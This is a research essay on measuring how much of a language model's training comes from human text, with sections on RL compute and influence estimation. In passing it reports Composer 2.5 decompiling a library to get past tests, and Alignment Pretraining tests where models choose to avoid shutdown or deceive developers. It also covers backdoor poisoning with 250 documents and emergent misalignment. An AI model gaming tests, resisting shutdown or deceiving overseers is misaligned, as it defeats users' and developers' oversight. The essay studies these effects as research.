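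Other reasoning models needed even less. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 chip-hours of RL, which Epoch AI estimates at under 1% of the compute used to train the original base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 90 RL updates, each using eight attempts at each of 64 problems, which together took less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. But both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' models, DeepSeek-R1 for NVIDIA and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft. A compute share can be tiny because another company has already done the RL.

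In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced that the company had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times more compute than before. If this means that RL used as much compute as pretraining, RL was half of the total and the human share was at most 50%. The phrase could also refer to the number of chips, in which case we would know little about how long they ran. xAI gave no absolute figures.

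Reports disagree on what Grok 4's tenfold RL compute is being compared with. According to The Information, xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba credited the cluster with enabling ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Both may be true, but only the comparison with Grok 3 shows how xAI's own training changed, and neither gives the share of Grok 4's training compute that went to RL.

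For Composer 1.5, in February 2026, Cursor kept the pretrained model behind Composer 1 and scaled up RL by a factor of 20. Post-training ended up using more compute than pretraining, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a guide from a marketing company. That puts the human share of compute below 50%, unless some of the post-training imitated human examples.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, with 85% of its compute going to what Cursor calls "additional training and RL". The remaining 15% is presumably what Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.5, had used on the model. If so, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot.

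It would be wrong to conclude that Composer 2.5's training was 15% human. The 85% includes continued pretraining on code, and Cursor hasn't published how much of it went there. The results would look like this if Moonshot's part were wholly human and all the code had human authors:

| Part of the added compute spent on continued pretraining | Calculation | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15% |
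| A quarter | 15 + 21 | 36% |
| Half | 15 + 42.5 | 58% |

RL probably took the larger part, given how much Cursor has written about expanding it, but this is a guess. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for the added pretraining as undisclosed, so we also don't know how much of it is model-written code.

Moonshot's part may not be wholly human either. Companies that build on an open model often start with one that has already had RL. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model, released in September, that Cognition made by applying RL to Moonshot's later Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already given extensive RL for coding tasks. Counting all training before Cognition's work as human imitation would wrongly include that RL, and the error grows as companies build on each other's models.

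### Compute spent on generating data

The invented example counts the compute used to generate text in RL, but not the compute used to write the trillion model-written tokens in pretraining. Writing those tokens with a model of the same size would take 2 units, which lowers the human share only from 53% to 52%. If the writer had ten times as many active parameters, writing them would take 20 units and the share would be 44%. If the developer then kept only a quarter of what the larger model wrote, it would take 80 units and the share would be 30%.

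Papers differ in how they account for the compute used to generate training data. *DeepSeek-R1* separately lists 5,000 chip-hours for creating fine-tuning data, about 3% of the hours it reports for R1-Zero and R1 together. Denain and Wu place the generation of synthetic data outside the final training run, along with experiments and models that a company never releases. They estimate that this other work took most of the spending on research and development compute at three companies. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending in 2024, 12% of the Chinese company Z.ai's over a similar twelve-month period and 23% of its competitor MiniMax's.

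Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data as well as the compute used for pretraining and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation they set out.

Counting the compute used to generate training text makes sense for a regulator. The Commission wants to know how capable a model might be, and a developer could otherwise stay under a threshold by having a large model write excellent training text for a small one. This is difficult in practice because much generated text never reaches the final corpus, so the developer has to decide which generation runs count toward which model.

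The case for including generation is weaker when measuring the human share. Training on a token takes 6N operations whether a person or a model wrote it. Generating it with a model of the same size takes another 2N, so counting generation would give a model-written token a third more weight than a human-written one, even though both are used the same way in the update. The difference arises only because a compute budget leaves out the work of human authors.

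The compute behind published synthetic datasets, such as NVIDIA's, is also hard to assign to individual developers. If each developer that uses a dataset counts all the compute used to generate it, the same compute is counted many times. If they divide that compute among themselves, every developer's human share rises whenever someone else downloads the data. RL rollouts rarely raise this problem, since a model usually generates them for its own training.

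Epoch AI raises the harder question of whether a small model's total should include the training of the larger model that wrote its data. Including it can reverse the result. Suppose the writer in the example, which has ten times as many active parameters, was trained on 10 trillion tokens that were 90% human. Its training adds 600 units, 540 of them from human text. The human share rises from 44% to 82%, although the small model's own training has not changed.

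The cleanest rule is to count the compute that the model being trained uses to generate its own attempts, and to report separately the compute used to generate other synthetic data. Readers interested in the regulator's question can still add the two figures.

### Costly training that teaches little

Critics of the compute count argue that it measures how much computation a stage uses, not what the model learned from it. Composer 1.5, which used twenty times as much post-training compute as Composer 1, may be an example. If its post-training used roughly as much compute as pretraining, the human share of compute fell from about 95% to 50% between the two models. In the benchmark results that Cursor published with Composer 2, Composer 1.5 scored 6 points higher than Composer 1 on Cursor's own test of coding tasks, 8 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 9 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual.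 Few people would say that these improvements, though real, replaced half of what the model was.

Diminishing returns are normal in RL. Khatri and colleagues found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_C is the rate after spending compute C, and A is the ceiling that the method approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B = 1, a run that stops at nine times C_mid reaches 90% of the possible gain, but it had already reached 50% after the first ninth of its compute. The remaining eight ninths therefore produced less than half of the run's gain.

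The ceiling, A, can also move with almost no change in compute. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer in more precise arithmetic. Two runs with the same compute share can therefore teach a model quite different amounts.

A model may learn almost nothing from the compute used at the start of RL. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model in which a learner makes T decisions in a row and receives a reward only if all are correct. If it gets each decision right with probability P, the chance that an attempt produces an update is Pᵀ. With six decisions, that chance is under 2% when P is 0.5 and 53% when P is 0.9, though an attempt uses the same compute in both cases. In their model, fine-tuning beforehand shortens the unproductive period, and the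 best share of compute to give RL can rise and fall as the total budget grows. Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split between pretraining and RL in their chess models. There is a separate dispute about how much information a rollout carries. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that RL provides around a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining.

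A compute share can also give new post-training methods far too little credit. Epoch AI gives an example with rounded costs. A model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer kind. Post-training is only 9% of the cheaper model's cost, but the new methods replaced $180 million of pretraining.

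Defenders of the measure can reasonably reply that pretraining has diminishing returns too. A model usually learns less from the last trillion tokens of web text than from the first, and counting every operation equally ignores this in both stages. Developers also try to avoid wasting expensive compute. When Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Cognition still gained five or six points on many benchmarks starting from a model that had already had extensive RL. Companies don't keep paying for a stage that returns nothing, but their spending reflects only the gains they expect on the tasks they measure.

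The reply is stronger when the concern is exposure to reward rather than the amount learned. If RL tends to make a model optimize for its score, each further round gives it more chances to find a trick that works. Cursor noticed that Composer 2.5's workarounds became more sophisticated as its abilities grew. In one case, the model decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API when it was supposed to solve the problem itself. Compute is a fair indicator of how much of this pressure a developer has applied, but a much weaker indicator of how far the pressure changed the model.

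## The case for counting influence on behavior

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used RL to teach a small language model to answer with the string "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Some of the rollouts that contained the string earned a bonus reward. In an early version of the experiment, Nautiyal trained the model again without the rewarded rollouts. The share of test prompts that produced the string fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three pairs of runs. Leaving out an equal number of random rollouts changed nothing.

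A count of tokens or compute would give those two sets of rollouts about the same weight, although only one of them contributed to the habit. Most of the worry about a falling human share concerns causes like this one. Someone who sees Composer 2.5 decompile a library to get past its tests wants to know whether it would do that without RL. Tokens and compute measure what went into the training, and both totals would be the same if the model had learned nothing from it. Explaining why a model behaves as it does requires comparing it with what it would have been otherwise, and of the three measures, only influence makes that comparison.

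### Influence as a counterfactual

Let θ be the parameters of the finished model and θ₋S the parameters that the same training would have produced without some part S, which can be a document, a dataset or a whole stage. Let f be a score for a stated behavior, such as the percentage of tests passed. Then

influence of S on f = f(θ) − f(θ₋S)

The formula doesn't specify what "without S" means. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly and replacing one mixture of data with another. They warn that an estimate for one of these changes can't stand in for the others. For example, deleting the 11.7 trillion tokens of web text in Trinity Large's mix would leave 8.3 trillion synthetic tokens and a much shorter training run, so the model would probably get worse at nearly everything.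 Replacing them with the same number of synthetic tokens would keep the run the same length, and the decline might be far smaller. Deletion measures how much the model depended on that text, while replacement measures how much it mattered that people wrote it. People who ask about the human share usually want the second measurement, but deletion is the more common experiment.

Two training runs on the same data can also produce models that behave differently by chance. Nautiyal ran the main experiment three times with identical settings, and the finished models produced the string in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. A fair measurement therefore needs several runs with S and several without it.

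The most direct way to measure the influence of training data is to retrain the model without it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, first on a full corpus and then on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern. One pattern was that words like "anymore" normally need a negative, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not. With 5.6 billion training tokens, the full model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs and the filtered model in 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The deleted sentences therefore had an influence of 32 percentage points on this behavior.

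Facts were harder to remove. When the researchers deleted sentences that supported facts in a Wikipedia corpus, accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, the model no longer confused it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital. Influence can therefore be negative, unlike a count of tokens or compute.

Retraining a frontier model for each question costs too much, so every other method is an attempt to predict what retraining would show. Small models are an imperfect substitute, as Microsoft AI found when the ranking of two pretraining mixes reversed at larger scale.

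### Estimating influence without retraining

The classic estimator is the *influence function*, which statisticians developed long before language models. For a training document z and a query q, such as one particular answer, Sindlinger and colleagues write it as

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) has one number per parameter, showing how strongly the document pulls on it. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives describing how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model. If the loss rises steeply when a parameter moves, the rest of the data is holding that parameter in place, and one document can barely shift it. The same pull moves a parameter much further where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pulls into movements. Multiplying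 by ∇L(q) then shows whether those movements made the answer more probable (a positive score) or less.

Suppose a model has two parameters, both gradients are (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. Without the Hessian, the score is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, and four fifths comes from the first parameter. With the Hessian, the score is 4/4 + 1/0.5 = 3, and two thirds comes from the second. Ignoring curvature can therefore credit the wrong documents.

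For a model with a trillion parameters, H would have 10²⁴ entries, so practical versions approximate it. One method, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller tables. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers rarely train a neural network that far. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the standard mathematical repairs shift the score away from the effect of removing a document.

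Another family of methods follows the training run itself. The simplest, TracIn, takes a set of saved checkpoints and adds up how well two gradients agree at each. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, give the formula as

score(z) = Σ_τ η_τ ∇L(z, θ_τ) · ∇L(V, θ_τ)

Here V is a set of examples of the behavior, τ runs over the checkpoints, θ_τ is the model at each one, and η_τ is the learning rate there. If the two gradients point in similar directions, an update on z also made the examples in V more probable. The method needs no Hessian and makes no assumption about where training ends. But it treats each update's effect as lasting unchanged to the end of the run, so a document still gets full credit even if training on the next trillion tokens erased what the model learned from it.

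More careful methods carry the effect of each update forward through all the later ones. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates against retraining and found that a mismatch in the optimizer was a major source of error. The usual derivations assume the plain update from the previous section, θ_new = θ_old − ηg. Most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues corrected for this and compared the estimated and true order of examples by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

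| Model and learning rate | Plain update assumed | AdamW accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, highest tested | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, lowest tested | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, highest tested | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, lowest tested | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even after the correction, the error grew with the learning rate and with the amount of training that followed the example. This is a problem for measuring the human share, because most human text comes in pretraining, before the rest of the training.

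### Skipping a whole stage

The human share calls for the influence of large groups of data. Adding up the scores of single documents won't do, since, as Matlin and colleagues point out, the sum need not equal the effect of the group. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, define the influence of a stage directly:

τ_S = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S))

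S is now the set of updates in the stage, K is the total number of updates, and γ measures behavior on an input x, usually as the log-probability of the right answer. θ_K is the finished model, and θ_K(0_S) is the model that training would have produced if it had skipped only the updates in S.

To estimate this without retraining, Zhang and colleagues take the change each update in the stage made to the parameters and multiply it by a matrix for every later update. Each matrix describes how a small difference in the parameters would grow or shrink during that later update. For the simplest kind of update, the matrix is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a difference unchanged. The product estimates how much of the final parameters is due to the original update. They multiply it by the gradient of γ to get the effect on the behavior, then sum the effects of all updates in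 the stage. The part that takes the most compute doesn't depend on γ, so its result can be reused for any number of behaviors.

In one test, the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with every 4 left out, then inserted a single image of a 4 at step 30. The estimator gave that update the highest positive effect on recognizing other 4s and a slightly negative effect on recognizing 9s, which look similar. In another, they divided the training of a toxicity classifier, built on Google's language model Gemma 3, into ten stages and looked for those that had taught it to associate toxicity with words about race, gender or religion. When they retrained the classifier without the three highest-scoring stages, the association weakened.

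They also trained models in three stages, retrained them with one stage missing, and correlated the estimated effects with the real ones across test examples:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These are good results for finding which examples a stage affected most, but correlation is unaffected by scale, and a share depends on it. Suppose two stages have true effects of 60 and 40 points, so the first stage's share is 60%. If the estimates for the second stage are all double the true values, their correlation with the true values is still 1, but the first stage's share falls to 60 / 140, or 43%.

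The method is also far from covering frontier training. It handles gradient descent with momentum (a running average of past gradients) but not AdamW. The largest language model whose size the paper states is Pythia-410M, for which the researchers trained only 788,000 added parameters and estimated the effect of a stage of 20 updates. All the language experiments started from a pretrained model, and none included RL. The upper bound that Zhang and colleagues prove on the error grows exponentially with the amount of training after the stage begins, so late fine-tuning is the best case for the method and pretraining is the worst.

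The definition is also ambiguous for RL. In these experiments, the later stages keep the same data when an earlier stage is missing. In RL, however, the model generates its own training data, and without the earlier stage it would generate different data. Applying the definition to RL therefore means choosing whether to replay the old rollouts or let the altered model generate new ones.

### Movement towards the final model

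One way to avoid choosing a behavior is to use the finished model as the target. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, published in August, measure how much closer each batch brings the parameters to their final values:

influence of batch t = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖²

θ* stands for the final parameters, and θ_t and θ_{t+1} for those before and after the batch. The double bars mean distance. Over a whole run, the intermediate distances cancel and the influences add up to the squared distance between the first and last parameters, so the percentages always sum to 100.

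The researchers applied this to 18 configurations of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers had saved 154 checkpoints of each. At many points in each run, Nishida and colleagues sampled training text from 26 subject areas and compared the most and least influential 5% of samples. Early in training, science and computing texts were common among the least influential samples. Later, books and literature replaced them in that group, and scientific and technical texts became more common among the most influential. This shift from literature to STEM appeared in models of all sizes, but later in small ones.

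The role of difficult text changed during training too. In the middle of training, the fifth of samples that were hardest for a finished model to predict supplied about 25% of the influence, and the easiest fifth about 15%. Towards the end, 8 to 10% of all samples moved the model away from its final parameters, compared with at most about 1% for most of the first half. If this measure is right, how a page of a novel or a physics paper affects the model depends heavily on when it appears, and token and compute counts don't measure that.

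Using the same formula to compare pretraining with RL would be a mistake. Imagine a single parameter that starts at 0 and ends at 10. Moving it from 0 to 1 reduces its squared distance from the endpoint from 100 to 81, which earns a credit of 19, while an equal move from 9 to 10 earns only 1. If pretraining took the parameter to 9 and RL did the rest, RL would get 1% of the credit for 10% of the movement. This matters less for Nishida and colleagues' own comparisons, because the texts they compare come from the same point in training.

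The measure also depends on where the run stops. When the researchers used a checkpoint from shortly before the end as the target, the ranking of samples hardly changed, but with much earlier checkpoints it changed markedly. To divide each batch's contribution among its examples, they assumed plain gradient descent, although Pythia's developers used an adaptive optimizer. Movement towards the final parameters also doesn't show what would have happened without a given batch. If a batch of physics papers had been missing, later batches might have moved the model to much the same parameters.

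### One model, many human shares

Nishida and colleagues also scored the same training text by its effect on particular behaviors. They used a method like TracIn to estimate how the text affected the model's ability to predict new text in one of four subject areas: literature, science, computing or hobbies. Which texts were most and least influential depended heavily on the area they chose, and the change from literature to STEM didn't appear consistently.

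The same share of a corpus can influence different behaviors by different amounts. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and others ranked documents by their influence on a 160-million-parameter model's toxic output. Removing the top-ranked half of the corpus reduced toxicity by 33%, but it also worsened the model's general prediction of text by 21% and its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 13%.

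Anyone reporting an influence share therefore has to say which behavior it describes, and a model has as many human shares as there are behaviors to test. Any single figure depends on the choice of tests as much as on the model. In the invented example from the first section, the human share was 99% for a geography quiz and 55% for long coding tasks. Weighting them equally gives an average of 77%. Giving coding nine tenths of the weight lowers the average to 59%, and giving geography nine tenths raises it to 95%.

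Influence is measured separately for each behavior, so it is hard to put in a headline, but it suits the questions people have. Someone concerned about score-chasing can measure how much RL influences it, and the answer won't depend on how many capitals the model can name. Developers could choose behaviors that give flattering results, so those who publish influence shares should fix the list of tests before measuring.

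### How well the estimates work

Nautiyal designed the experiment to check estimates of influence in RL. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, first had 200 updates of supervised fine-tuning on ten examples of the habit, so that RL would have something to reinforce. RL then ran for 1,000 steps, with the bonus available only in the first 200. This case is easy by design, because the behavior has a single cause, concentrated in time, and any text search can detect it.

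Each method had to pick out the rewarded rollouts. Random selection would be right about 9% of the time. The best targeted methods, which compare a rollout's gradient with the gradient of producing the string, were right 39 to 42% of the time. Ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the habit, was also right 39 to 42% of the time, and it matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

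This happened because a group produces no update if its rollouts all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps that contained rewarded rollouts tended to have large gradients. The methods found the steps in which the model learned something, but among those steps they did no better than chance at finding the rollouts responsible, because they gave every rollout in a step the same score.

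Nautiyal then scored rollouts one at a time, using new ones generated from a saved checkpoint. The test was whether a method ranked a rollout with the string above another from the same group without it, so guessing would score 0.5. One complication was that the model had already learned the habit well, which made responses with the string more fluent, in the sense that the model found them more probable. Fluency alone predicted the string at least as well as the gradient methods did. After an adjustment for fluency, these were the results:

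| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Direction worked in the second and third runs, and size worked in the first and third. When Nautiyal generated new rollouts from the second model, the score for direction dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, which is too close to guessing to count as a success. A researcher with only one run, or one set of rollouts, could have reported either result in good faith.

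One signal that did hold in all three runs was that the gradient of the string's own tokens pointed in the same direction as a target built from places where the model actually used the string. Scoring a whole response hides this signal because the response contains only a few such tokens among hundreds of others. Coalson and others similarly found that deleting the highest-ranked tenth of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while suppressing particular tokens during training reduced it four- to tenfold. Scoring tokens may therefore work better than scoring documents or rollouts. However, a meaningless string is an easy test, since a habit such as flattery has no single token that identifies it.

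Nautiyal's methods also ignore what happens after an update. In RL, a rollout changes the model, and the changed model then generates different rollouts. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, include both effects in their definition, so that removing a sample means letting the altered model collect new data. Their estimator passes a small difference in the parameters, Δ, from one update to the next:

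Δ_new = A Δ_old + B Δ_start

A describes how the update directly changes the difference, and B describes how a difference at the start of the round alters the rollouts collected during it. A short-term score can have the wrong sign. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some samples that steadied the lander seemed harmful when the researchers looked only at the next update, but helpful when they followed the effect over several rounds.

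Estimating influence over a longer stretch of training predicts results better than TracIn does, but still weakly. Liu and colleagues removed groups of samples, retrained with new rollouts over two rounds, and compared the results with their predictions. The rank correlation was 0.19 on one simulated walking task and 0.22 on another, against 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Noise in the retrained runs may explain some of the shortfall. Leaving out the term with B, which represents the effect on later rollouts, hardly changed the correlations. This suggests that the effect was small, but it had little time to build up in two rounds. The researchers say that it could dominate in other settings.

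Weak estimates can still help select data. By discarding the samples scored as most harmful, Liu and colleagues reached the same performance with 43% fewer rollouts on average across six control tasks. They also reduced toxic output from a 2.7-billion-parameter language model more than three times as fast as ordinary training did. Shu and colleagues dropped rollouts whose gradients disagreed with those of solutions people preferred, and improved results on nearly all their tests of mathematics, physics and social reasoning. Filtering only requires scores that tell good samples from bad more often than not, whereas calculating a human share requires the correct size of every effect, including the many small ones. Success at filtering is therefore little evidence that the shares would be accurate.

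Estimates for pretraining do better, but their accuracy varies. Sindlinger and colleagues knew from their retraining which sentences had taught the model a pattern, so they could check whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", for which an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris without France.

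Some of these apparent misses are probably correct. "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the full pattern were related to it in a similar way. The models were small, and the researchers had only one run of each, so the exact percentages could change.

Confusing one human-written sentence with another doesn't affect the human share, since both have h = 1. The confusion matters when a corpus contains both web pages and a model's rephrasings of them, as Trinity Large's does. If an estimator can't identify which of two similar texts the model learned a fact from, it can't determine whether to credit a person's wording or a machine's. Work on fine-tuning gives no more reason for confidence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded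 only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

### Pretraining and RL together

There appears to be no published estimate of influence that covers both pretraining and RL in a frontier model. The existing work stops well short of that in size or in the stages it includes:

| Work | Training examined | Largest language model with a stated size |
|---|---|---|
| Nishida and colleagues | Pretraining | 12 billion parameters |
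| Zhang and colleagues | Stages of fine-tuning | 410 million |
| Liu and colleagues | RL | 2.7 billion |
| Nautiyal | RL after brief fine-tuning | 1.5 billion |

The closest attempts to cross from one stage to another deal with supervised fine-tuning. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) proposed a way to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to its pretraining data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extended the idea to dolly-v2-3b, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. Their formula is

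I(z, x) = ∇f(x, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)

The labels pt and ft mark the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Read from right to left, the formula converts the pull of a pretraining document into a change in the pretrained model's parameters, then converts that into a change in the fine-tuned model's parameters. The constant α reflects an assumption that fine-tuning kept the parameters close to their pretrained values.

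This is enough to suggest which documents influenced an answer, but not to calculate a share. Bao and colleagues first narrow the corpus to documents that resemble the query and score only those, so they have no total to divide by. RL would also be hard to fit into the formula, because H_ft describes a fixed set of examples and rollouts change as the model learns. Because of this difficulty, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, a 2024 paper on training from human preferences, could not apply the method directly to the language model that RL had trained, so it measured how training examples influenced the reward model, which scores the rollouts.

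Cost and record-keeping are also obstacles. Zhang and colleagues' method requires a record of the whole training run, including the optimizer's state. At one byte per parameter, saving the parameters of a trillion-parameter model after each of 500,000 updates would take about 500 petabytes, not counting the optimizer's state. Shen and colleagues turned to chess partly because they thought systematic experiments across both stages were too expensive with ordinary language models, and that the pretraining text was too uncontrolled to show which stage a behavior came from.

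A developer can measure the influence of the last training stage exactly, at least for the run it carried out. If RL came last, the developer can give the same tests to the final model and to the checkpoint saved just before RL began. It can't measure the influence of pretraining this way, because without pretraining, RL would start from random parameters and the model would almost never produce an answer that earns a reward.

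## Can a small share of the data decide how a model behaves?

Nobody can yet measure influence across the whole training of a frontier model, so people who want to predict behavior often use token shares instead. Researchers have shown how misleading this can be in smaller experiments, where they change a known part of the training data and observe the effect on the finished model.

### Small shares with large effects

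Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models of four sizes. They mixed in a few documents meant to create a *backdoor*, a response that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Here the response was gibberish. A set of 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, was enough at every size, while 100 documents were too few. These are the token shares when each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter:

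| Model size | Training tokens | Share from the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls more than twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in all four cases. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of planted examples largely determined the result even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

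Small additions can also teach useful skills. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text. They then picked the nine grammar tests on which it did worst, all below the 50% expected from guessing. For each test, they replaced 1% of the corpus with model-written text containing about 3,000 sentences of the relevant kind. Scores improved on eight of the nine. On a test of where "only" permits words like "ever", the score rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. Replacing 1% with random model-written text instead lowered the score from 20.9% to 17.0%, so the gain came from the content of the added text.

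On one test of reflexive pronouns, a hundredth of that amount produced most of the gain. About 30 sentences, in 0.01% of the corpus, raised the score from 37.2% to 72.3%. Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scores 49.6% on this test. But more targeted text didn't always help. The score on the "only" test fell from 41.9% to 31.0% when the share of targeted text rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the score on the ninth test never improved.

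These changes are narrow. The best-known broad effect is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model did so 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards for showing interesting behavior, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate. If each example had 500 tokens, the dataset would total 3 million tokens, or about 0.00002% of a pretraining run as long as Trinity Large's.

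Later work has confirmed the effect but found that it varies a great deal. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and found a stronger version after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. They cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost fully coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. However, Schreiber and Goldstein tested insecure code on 12 open models in two runs each, and only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Six thousand examples can therefore change a model's general behavior, but they don't do so reliably.

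Training data can change a model's behavior in ways that are not apparent from its content. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators and fine-tune a second model on the rest. That model can become more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentions animals.

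Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. With the same prompt in training and testing, one model mentioned wolves in 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training. With no system prompt at test time, it mentioned them in 13%. Subliminal learning is weak evidence about how developers' main training runs shape models, but it shows that two sets of number lists, equal in length and alike to any reader, can change a model's behavior in different ways.

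### Adding text about AI to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the result most relevant to general conduct. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For some models, about 1% of the tokens came from model-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well, and for others, from documents in which it acts badly. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

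The researchers then put the models in the position of an AI assistant and had them choose between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. They wrote documents to match one set of questions and held back a second set, for which they wrote none. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action:

| Training text | Matched questions | Held-back questions |
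|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A filter that removed more than 9% of the pretraining corpus lowered the rate on matched questions by 14 percentage points. Adding text about well-behaved AI, at 1% of the data, lowered it by 36 points, and the improvement carried over to the held-back questions. The same amount of text about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only 6 points, and only on the matched questions. Both additions had the same token share, so token share can't explain the difference between their effects.

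One possible reason is that ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more teaches the model little. Tice and colleagues also note that many of their positive documents show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it. A filtered corpus contains few such examples.

### Large shares with modest effects

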